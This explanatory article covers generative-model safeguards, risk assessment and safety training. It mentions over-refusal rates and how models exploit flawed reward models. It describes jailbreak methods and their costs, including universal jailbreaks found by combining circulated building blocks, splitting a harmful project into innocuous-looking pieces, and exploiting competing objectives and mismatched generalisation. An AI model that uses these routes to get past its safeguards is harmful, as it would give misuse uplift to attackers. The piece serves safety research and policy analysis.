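# Risk assessment and guardrails for generative models: what safety alignment can and cannot guarantee against harmful outputs

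## Harmful outputs, safeguards and the meaning of a guarantee

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces text, code, images or video in response to a prompt. The ability that lets it draft a letter or debug a program also lets it write a scam email or explain how to make a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures against harmful outputs or misuse. The two main kinds are safety alignment and guardrails. Safety alignment trains the model itself to decline harmful requests or redirect them safely. A guardrail is a check that operates outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and blocks, changes or reroutes prompts or outputs. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked.

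"Alignment" on its own has a wider sense. In *Securing the Future of GenAI*, a write-up of a workshop of policy and technology researchers, Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) use it to mean training a model so that it always performs as desired. They point out that a perfectly aligned model would be safe by definition, but nobody knows how to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that technical safeguards "do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts". It is hard to say how much they do prevent, partly because of the way models produce their answers.

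### Why one prompt can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the answer so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and repeats. For a prompt c and an answer x made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

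p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

A model has a distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and each user receives one sample from it. A setting called temperature controls the spread. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be chosen. Image generators typically start from random noise, so the same prompt can also produce different images.

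This randomness affects whether a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), varying the temperature and random seed. Depending on the model, responses to 18 to 28% of the prompts switched at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Responses to about 5 to 12% switched even at temperature zero, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the graphics hardware and noise in the model that graded the answers.

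Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the underlying quantity a name. Let h(x; c) equal 1 when a judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful, marks the answer x to the prompt c as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The query-risk of the prompt is then

Q(c) = P[h(x; c) = 1], with x drawn from p(· | c).

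In one study, five safety-trained open-weight models were asked 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern for a small Gemma model, whose failure estimates were near zero after a few samples, then climbed and levelled off.

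A question with a query-risk of one in 10,000 still gets a safe answer nearly every time, but a person who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, because 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.63. A busy service can reach such volumes through ordinary use. Angell and colleagues note that at a risk of one in a million per query, a million queries a day yield one harmful output a day on average. Harmful answers may well be much rarer in larger commercial models than in these small ones, and probabilities that low are themselves hard to measure.

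### One request through a deployed system

Most people use a generative model as part of a larger system. Computer scientist Bo Li's *Risk Assessment, Safety Enhancement, and Guardrails for Generative Models* divides a safe system into three components: risk testing, model alignment, and moderation of inputs and outputs. A commercial service adds accounts and records. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes all of these safeguards for a model that the company places at its Critical level of cyber capability. Suppose a user asks Astra to write a working exploit for a software flaw.

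OpenAI sets some limits by account, before the model generates any output. It gives vetted security teams an access tier called Daybreak Blue and applies stricter limits than normal to accounts it has assessed as risky. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that a group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and that the wider defensive tier would follow.

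Next, a fast classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories, checks the messages and passes conversations about biological, chemical or cyber topics to a slower second model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. Meanwhile, Astra itself answers or declines, which is where safety alignment acts. As the answer forms, another set of classifiers monitors patterns of activity inside the network in higher-risk uses. If a pattern suggests harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check is complete. The safety reasoner blocks any response that falls into the high-risk part of its taxonomy.

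The last safeguard tracks account activity over time, since repeated attempts to chain exploits together are more concerning than a single exploit request, which may not indicate misuse. OpenAI sends accounts that cross set thresholds to automated and sometimes human review, which can lead to extra monitoring, a stricter setting, an invitation to apply for vetted access, or a ban.

The *International AI Safety Report* calls this layering "defence-in-depth". Its value depends on the layers failing on different requests. If the model's training and an output check each miss 1% of harmful requests, the system misses one in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but one in 100 when the same requests defeat both. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This is sensible, but a stated intention is weaker evidence of independence than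 a measurement of how often the layers fail together.

### Who is asking

The person at the keyboard matters as much as the machinery, and three kinds of user put quite different loads on it.

Ordinary users mean no harm, but they may get a harmful output by accident or act on one without understanding it. Christodorescu and colleagues note that less knowledgeable users have already caused harm inadvertently. Strict safeguards also affect ordinary users through over-refusal, the blocking or declining of harmless requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's previous model, but allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

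The curious tester wants to see whether the safeguards break and has no plan for the output. A single tester does little damage, but problems arise when testers publish their methods. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, largely from academic papers, code repositories, forums, social media and chat servers where people share and refine them. Developers patch the exact wordings that circulate widely, so the team expected verbatim copies to work less well. The mechanism behind the wording still carries over.

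A determined adversary has a harmful goal and keeps trying. OpenAI's list of such adversaries for biological and chemical weapons includes lone individuals, non-state groups, state programmes and insiders. They would probably need tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so one lapse by the model is seldom enough. OpenAI says it therefore worries less about a single response getting past a single layer of safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, determined adversaries might divide a project into pieces that each look permissible or, as Timm and colleagues warn, take the request to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards.

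### Harmful by whose rules

Judging whether an output is harmful requires a rule, and the rule varies by company, country and user. OpenAI's evaluations count a response as safe if the company's safety policies do not disallow it, while Anthropic tests its Sonnet 5 model on prompts related to its own Usage Policy. Li finds that companies' lists of safety categories differ in emphasis. Governments differ more, according to a 2024 comparison by Christodorescu and colleagues. Chinese rules put great weight on illegal content, including content that fails to uphold core party values, while the European Union stressed harms from algorithmic decisions and the United States stressed misuse and national security. Rules can also vary within one company, as OpenAI sets tighter limits on some subjects for users under 18.

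"Harmful output" therefore means an output that a stated policy forbids because of the harm it can do. A failure rate has no meaning without such a policy. Where the policy is vague, the model tends to behave less consistently. In Larsen's tests, 89% of the prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 answers fell into the same category. None of the self-harm prompts were unstable, though there were only 15 of them. Larsen's explanation is that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves it unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm at all.

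Even under a clear policy, some requests are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful applications. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge reliably from a distance. A licensed fireworks operator and someone building a bomb could send exactly the same message. OpenAI's o3, whose safety training centred on when to refuse, answered in full, but it refused when the team asked for the same information slightly more bluntly. The new wording changed the intent that the model inferred, although the answer would have been just as useful to a bomber in either case.

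Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that it is better to judge the output. Their policy asks whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a general overview may be allowed even when working figures are not. GPT-5, trained on that principle, withheld the figures in the fireworks case and pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data, which makes it less useful to the licensed operator. Intent still matters under the policy. When a user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse even general information that it would otherwise give. This is why the judge h(x; c) above takes both the answer and the prompt.

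The fireworks case reflects a wider problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) holds a task fixed and varies the apparent purpose from benign through dual-use to malicious. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across the matched versions, and some switched behaviour after minor paraphrases. A safeguard that has only the text of a prompt cannot determine who typed it, so it will refuse some benign users, help some malicious ones, or both.

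### Four meanings of a guarantee

When a developer, a regulator or a critic says that a safeguard does or does not "guarantee" safety, the word can stand for any of four claims:

1. Absolute: the system gives no harmful output for any prompt.
2. Statistical: on prompts from a stated distribution, the rate of harmful outputs stays below a stated level.
3. Certified: a proof bounds the failures within a formally defined set of prompts, outputs or data.
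4. Cost-based: an attacker has to spend at least a stated amount of money, time or skill to get a harmful output.

A safeguard can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each kind of safeguard needs judging against all four.

The public tends to hear the absolute claim, that a model will never produce harmful output, but no developer of a general-purpose model can currently support it. Sampling alone makes it doubtful, because a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero. Unless the operator cuts off the unlikely tokens or a guardrail catches the result, every possible text has some chance of appearing, including harmful text. OpenAI writes that any model based on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a whole class of harmful requests. Its own searches before the release of Astra found new jailbreaks that elicited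 help with exploits, and it then worked to close those jailbreaks.

A statistical guarantee is achievable because a tester can draw prompts, count failures and put a margin of error on the result. Formally, for a distribution D of prompts and a tolerated level α, the guarantee is that the average of Q(c) over prompts c drawn from D is at most α. It therefore depends on the choice of D. OpenAI warns that the error rates on its deliberately difficult test prompts do not represent ordinary traffic, and rates measured on ordinary traffic are just as poor a guide to difficult prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no hostile purpose can change a prompt's query-risk by several orders of magnitude. If a service fails on one in 100,000 of its everyday prompts, that figure is informative for an ordinary user. An adversary could still succeed at every attempt, because he chooses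 prompts that work and they make up a tiny share of the traffic.

A certificate limits a model's risk with a proof instead of a count of observed failures. Li asks whether developers can provably keep the risk of a model's outputs below a desired level, and presents bounds of this kind for language models with and without access to a store of documents. A proof applies only to the set of inputs it covers, and nobody has usefully defined the set of everything a hostile person might type. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, current verification methods rely on assumptions and seldom match the performance of ordinary models. Proofs can also show that some kinds of filtering cannot succeed in general.

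The cost-based claim is that harmful outputs are difficult to obtain, not that they are impossible. OpenAI's stated aim for Astra is that an attacker should need considerable time and effort to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of finding one in dollars. In July 2026, they ran 1,000 random combinations of their building blocks against four leading models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models it gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding one this way.

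These costs are for one method of attack, and another may be cheaper. Of 500 combinations that experts chose by hand, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. The study left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and it notes that meeting its standard "does not guarantee a secure model". A true minimum cost would have to hold for every attacker, including one who copies a working jailbreak from a forum for free.

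## Assessing risk before choosing safeguards

A $58 jailbreak may be alarming or trivial, depending on what the output would let someone do. Developers therefore need to assess risk before deciding which requests to block and how much effort to put into blocking them. The assessor lists the hazards and writes a threat model for each, stating who might cause the harm and with what skills, access and number of attempts. They then break the scenario into stages, estimate its likelihood and severity, compare the result with what would happen without the model, and set a threshold at which the developer must act.

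### Where hazard lists come from

A hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) takes these definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A hazard list contains no estimates of risk, but any hazard left off it will probably be missing from the rest of the assessment too.

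The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists twelve risks in the 2024 generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST consulted a public working group and included only risks with existing empirical evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The twelve include information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, environmental impacts, and untraceable third-party components, and no check on outputs could address the last two. The profile is still on the framework's web page, where NIST has since added a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure.

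AILuminate also has twelve categories, but different ones. It is a benchmark, or standard test, from the nonprofit MLCommons. An open working group, made up mainly of researchers and engineers, chose the hazards by consensus. Version 1.0 tests whether a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a single text prompt, so the list favours hazards that show up in one reply, such as hate, defamation or encouragement of self-harm. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Their test prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users who either ask directly or know a few simple tricks. The prompts do not imitate an expert who adapts to the model's replies, and the team expects such a person to get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. A good AILuminate grade is therefore weak evidence that a model will respond safely to determined adversaries.

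The third list comes from rules that companies and governments had already written. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), a team from Virtue AI, Stanford and other institutions read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and sixteen policies from nine AI developers. They went through every line without help from a language model and extracted 314 categories of risk, which they grouped into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) bases a safety test on the same scheme.

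This method suits a definition of harmful output that depends on stated policies, and it shows differences between policies that a shorter list would miss. Many companies prohibit harassment, but none of their policies named more than six of the eleven kinds of harassment that the team found across all of them. The US executive order of 2023 covered harm to workers, which no company policy mentioned. However, a longer list is not necessarily better. AIR 2024 includes categories from Chinese rules, such as "subverting state power", whose enforcement the team describes as censorship. The method also misses hazards that nobody has yet regulated or prohibited. The team left out the policies that companies use to decide whether a model is too capable to release, because it was looking for prohibited uses.

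NIST explicitly lists non-consensual intimate images as a risk, but in AIR 2024, only Stability AI's policy covered non-consensual nudity. AILuminate treats sharing such images as a sex-related crime, but a text-only benchmark cannot show whether an image generator will make them. NIST also warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, whereas AILuminate's graders accept medical advice that carries a disclaimer, even if the advice is false. An assessor who relies on one list can miss hazards that it omits or tests poorly, so it is safer to combine several lists and record why any hazard was dropped.

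### From a hazard to a scenario

"Cyberattack" is too broad a hazard to estimate. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a six-step framework that begins by identifying the threat: the type of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who the attackers are and what resources they have, since a lone hacker and a state agency would use different methods. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for often grouping together cyber threats that need separate analysis, such as finding software flaws and creating malware.

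Most serious harms require the attacker to succeed at several things in turn. Let qᵢ be the chance of completing stage i, given success at all the earlier stages. The chance of completing the whole scenario is

p = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₖ

A model's help matters most at the stages of an attack where people usually fail. If a model raises the chance of success at one stage from 10% to 50%, the overall chance becomes five times higher, provided the other stages stay the same. Raising the chance at another stage from 90% to 100% increases the overall chance by only a ninth. An alarming answer may therefore add little risk if it helps with something most attackers could already do.

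NIST makes a similar point about chemical and biological weapons. The effect of generative AI depends on what the main barriers are, and access to information may not be one of them, since producing a weapon still takes expertise, materials and infrastructure. Breaking a scenario into stages also reveals defences outside the model. A scam email has to get past spam filters whether a person or a model wrote it, and social media platforms can remove abusive images after someone has made them.

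The same approach works for accidents. The false patient summary causes harm only if the model produces the error, the doctor believes it, and nobody catches it before treatment. There is no attacker, so the assessor counts uses of the system instead of attempts to misuse it.

### The expected-harm formula

For one scenario, let N be the number of attempts over some period and b the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Let p₁ be the chance of causing the harm with the model's help and p₀ the chance without it, using other available tools. Let v be the severity, which is the harm done by one success, in lives, money or another consistent unit.

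People whom the safeguards stop can still fall back on their other tools, so the expected harm with the model in the world is

N · [b · p₁ + (1 − b) · p₀] · v

Without the model it would be N · p₀ · v. Subtracting the second from the first leaves N · b · (p₁ − p₀) · v. The difference p₁ − p₀ is the uplift, u, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of causing harm over the other tools available. Adding up all the scenarios s gives the expected added harm:

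H = Σₛ Nₛ · bₛ · uₛ · vₛ

H is the sum, over all scenarios, of the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of getting past the safeguards (b), the uplift and the severity. If b reflects all the developer's safeguards as they work in practice, H is the residual harm, which is the marginal harm still expected with those safeguards in place.

The formula shows why assessment should come first. Safety alignment and guardrails mostly work by lowering b. If uplift in a scenario is close to zero, even a perfect guardrail prevents almost no harm, while any over-refusal it causes still burdens harmless users. If uplift and severity are both high, even a small b may leave too much risk.

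Each term is easy to fill with the wrong number. The value of b must apply to a whole attempt, which may include thousands of prompts and need dozens of correct answers, and not to the query-risk of a single prompt. Uplift is a difference in probability, but experiments often report a ratio, p₁/p₀. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds one in a million, whereas raising a 50% chance to 60% adds ten percentage points.

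The terms also affect one another. People skilled enough to defeat the safeguards may need less help with the rest of the project, so multiplying the average b by the average u can exaggerate the harm. Splitting a scenario by type of attacker reduces this problem. The formula above also keeps N the same with and without the model, but a convenient tool could tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. For these extra attempts, the whole chance of success counts as added harm, including the part that does not depend on the model's answers.

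An average can hide the possibility of a catastrophe. An expected harm of one death a year could mean one death every year or a one-in-a-million annual chance of a million deaths. Regulators may reasonably want different safeguards for the two cases, so an assessment should report severe scenarios separately as well as including them in the total.

Reliable values for these terms are scarce, so a range with stated assumptions is usually more honest than a single figure. NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and notes that some risks are unknown and others are hard to estimate because the systems have so many uses.

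### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

An assessor must choose what to compare a model with before measuring its uplift. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Kapoor and colleagues developed a framework for assessing how much open-weight models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond that posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. The assessor identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. The team checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. The conclusions of those six may still be correct, but the studies alone could not show that open models had increased the risk to society.

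In February 2024, the team assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases and reached very different conclusions. It judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. The team judged the marginal risk considerable for digitally altered intimate images, which already had real victims. Photoshop and face-swapping software had existed for years, but open image models could be fine-tuned (trained further) to depict a specific person, and non-experts could then run the result on an ordinary laptop.

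Such judgements can go out of date. The cyber example rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not drastically change the balance between attack and defence. The Critical cyber rating of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, is a good reason to repeat the analysis for today's open models, though it does not overturn the earlier result.

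A deeper objection to marginal risk is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every developer may release a model that raises the chance of some harm by up to 10% over the tools already available. Twenty successive releases could each pass this test and together raise the chance to about 6.7 times its original level (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). Competition can make this worse if each company justifies its own model by pointing to a rival's. Open-weight releases also make the increase hard to reverse, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

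A release decision should depend on what that release would change. If people can already download an equally useful model, withholding another one prevents little harm, and attributing the whole accumulated increase in risk to the new release would overstate its effect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere.

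The reply is right about a single release, but it does not solve the problem of accumulation. Assessors also need a second comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, and someone has to decide how much total increase is acceptable. Kapoor and colleagues allow for comparisons with several baselines, including hypothetical ones. In discussing biased systems, NIST similarly highlights cases where a person ends up worse off than with no AI system. A fixed baseline becomes harder to measure as AI spreads, because fewer people work without it.

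Even a sound comparison at release can miss later harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, and users can weaken its protections by training it further. The framework therefore proposes explicit triggers for evaluating what has changed. It reserves the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continuous monitoring, for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

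### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Measuring uplift directly requires people to attempt a task with and without a model. Earlier public studies in biology had mostly tested planning and information retrieval on paper, and the few in physical laboratories were short or had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger randomised trial from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

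Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled the skills needed to build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene-therapy research. The team gave them objectives but no protocols, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. For the internet group, the team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the team registered its main measure of success before the trial began.

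That measure was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no language models (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no significant benefit, but its result is compatible with a large one. If the true ratio were 2.62, language models would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

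The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. In a statistical analysis that pooled all the tasks, access to language models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit. The team chose this analysis after the trial because completion rates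 were low, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

In the chat records, the models provided usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text. Participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better in cell culture.

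Because the team had the providers' safety classifiers switched off, the trial gives evidence about u but very little about b. It also covered only part of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they carried out the tasks separately instead of combining them into one workflow. The participants were novices, so the results do not show how much the same models would have helped a trained biologist.

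The trial also cannot show what later models would do. Participants spent most of their time with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the final weeks. A newer model that reliably chose the right DNA fragments could remove one of the main obstacles, and users may also become better at getting useful answers. The result is a useful baseline for mid-2025, but it is not evidence that a 2026 model is safe, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

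### Turning estimates into thresholds

Ideally, a developer would release a model only if H were below an agreed level, but developers cannot observe how many people are planning an attack or know in advance how much harm each attack would do. Companies therefore often use capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a decision not to release. Under their frontier safety frameworks, also called responsible scaling or preparedness policies, they track capabilities in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is one such threshold.

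Capability is an imperfect proxy for uplift. Models had outperformed experts on some written biology tests before the Hong trial, yet the trial detected little benefit to novices who used them. A test can also underestimate the risk if the testers are worse at getting results from a model than its eventual users. Written tests are cheap enough to run on every new model and useful for deciding when to commission a slower human study, but they are a poor substitute for one.

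The European Union has built thresholds into a more formal process in the Safety and Security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the chapter's working groups. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Under Commitment 4, as reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, signatories set criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with its development, release or use. Commitment 5 requires them to apply appropriate safety measures throughout the model's life to keep those risks acceptable.

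The criteria are risk tiers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that these must be measurable, reflect the model's capabilities and exist before the provider decides. Shortly before release, the provider fully assesses the model against the tiers. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how the provider estimates how far its safeguards reduce each risk, then adds a safety margin for gaps in its tests and for the possibility that someone will circumvent the safeguards. In the formula, this means a provider should not treat the b it measured in its own tests as the b an attacker will face.

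The provider must also send the EU's AI Office a report on its risk analysis and safeguards before putting the model on the market. Another law firm, BCLP, notes that providers must repeat the risk assessment at least every twelve months, and sooner if there is doubt that their framework is adequate or that they are following it.

As CSET points out, the Code lets companies set the most important number, the level of risk they consider acceptable, but fixing it in advance stops them from relaxing it when a promising model exceeds it. A company could still set a generous limit from the start. Fixing the level also leaves the accumulation problem open, since several providers can each stay within their own limits while the total risk to the public keeps rising.

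## Safety training: what it changes in a model and what it leaves

Before safety training, a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The text includes harmful material, and the base model tends to answer a harmful question much as it would any other. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, and the safety-trained chat version gave none. Several training methods can produce a drop like this, and most build on earlier ones.

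### From example refusals to rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with well-written refusals and adjust the model's weights to make those refusals more probable. For a prompt c and a refusal made up of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The model learns to imitate good answers from start to finish, but this gives it no practice at recovering from a bad start.

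Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on the model's own answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. The main model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more probable. Let r(x; c) be the score of the answer x to the prompt c, let p be the model in training, and let p_ref be a frozen copy from before this stage. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

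E[r(x; c)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average score of the answers that p produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[p(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)], which grows as the two models' probabilities move apart. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, explain that without this penalty a model can exploit flaws in the reward model or start producing degenerate text. A common alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

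Human comparisons are expensive, and they leave the standard implicit in thousands of separate judgements. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts from written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and the rewritten answers become examples for fine-tuning. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human judgements about harm. Anyone can read the principles, which is an advantage, but they still affect the model only through examples and scores.

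### Reasoning over a policy and scoring the answer

OpenAI used deliberative alignment for o1 and o3, models that write out their reasoning before they answer. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, developers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and instruct a reasoning model to consult it. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model filters out unsafe results. They then remove the policy from the prompts and train on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. A reinforcement stage then rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

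Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, keeps this structure but allows three kinds of answer instead of two. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest alternatives. The larger change is in the reward. One score, from 0 to 1, records how well the answer complies with the policy, and severe violations get 0. Another, also from 0 to 1, records how much the answer helps the user, either directly or by pointing to something safer. The reward is their product:

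reward = helpfulness × safety

When the reward is the product of a safety score and a helpfulness score, a dangerous answer receives no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal receives little, so the model does best by helping as far as the policy allows. But it can sometimes gain reward by giving up a little safety for more helpfulness. An answer that scores 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness receives a higher reward than a fully compliant answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness.

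To isolate the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. The gap was wider between the commercial models, with GPT-5's share of safe answers exceeding o3's by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones. Those two models also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to safe-completion.

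Unsafe answers also became less harmful. An automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to a set of biology prompts as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If the grader is right, safe-completion also reduces uplift, because the unsafe answers contain less that an attacker can use.

The older methods remain in use alongside the newer ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning and preference methods such as RLHF and DPO as the typical way to align models for safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research on responses that offer explanations and safer alternatives instead of only refusing. It is harder to say which methods a developer used for a particular commercial model. OpenAI's account of safe-completion covers GPT-5 and is only indirect evidence of how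 the company trained GPT-6 Astra a year later.

### What stays in the model

None of the methods above finds dangerous knowledge in the weights and removes it. They change how likely the model is to express it. RLHF shows this clearly, because the ideal solution to its objective has a known form:

p*(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x; c) / λ)

In theory, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its score. If a harmful answer scores five points below a refusal and λ, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1, the odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. Halving λ increases the factor to about 22,000. No finite gap in scores reduces the odds to zero, so every answer the starting model could give remains possible. Real training only approximates this result and may do better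 or worse on a particular prompt.

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that a base model that has learned its training text well will reproduce the harmful behaviour in it, even in response to plain requests. They assume that the model can still produce harmful answers after alignment. In support, they cite experiments in which researchers obtained varied harmful answers from aligned models by changing only the sampling settings. Angell and colleagues also found harmful answers among thousands of samples from safety-trained models, which is consistent with this assumption.

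Su and colleagues also propose a small change to the RLHF objective that favours safe responses without making training more expensive. Their version resisted two standard collections of attacks better than ordinary RLHF and scored no worse on a general conversation test. It still works by shifting probabilities, so it makes the surviving knowledge harder to reach but does not remove it.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

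*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why attackers can still reach the knowledge that safety training leaves in a model. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes refusal conflict with the first two goals. RLHF builds some of this conflict into its objective, because it penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained behaviour.

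The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining is far broader than safety training, so a model has many abilities that its refusal examples never covered. It may correctly parse and answer a request in an unusual format that it would have refused in plain English.

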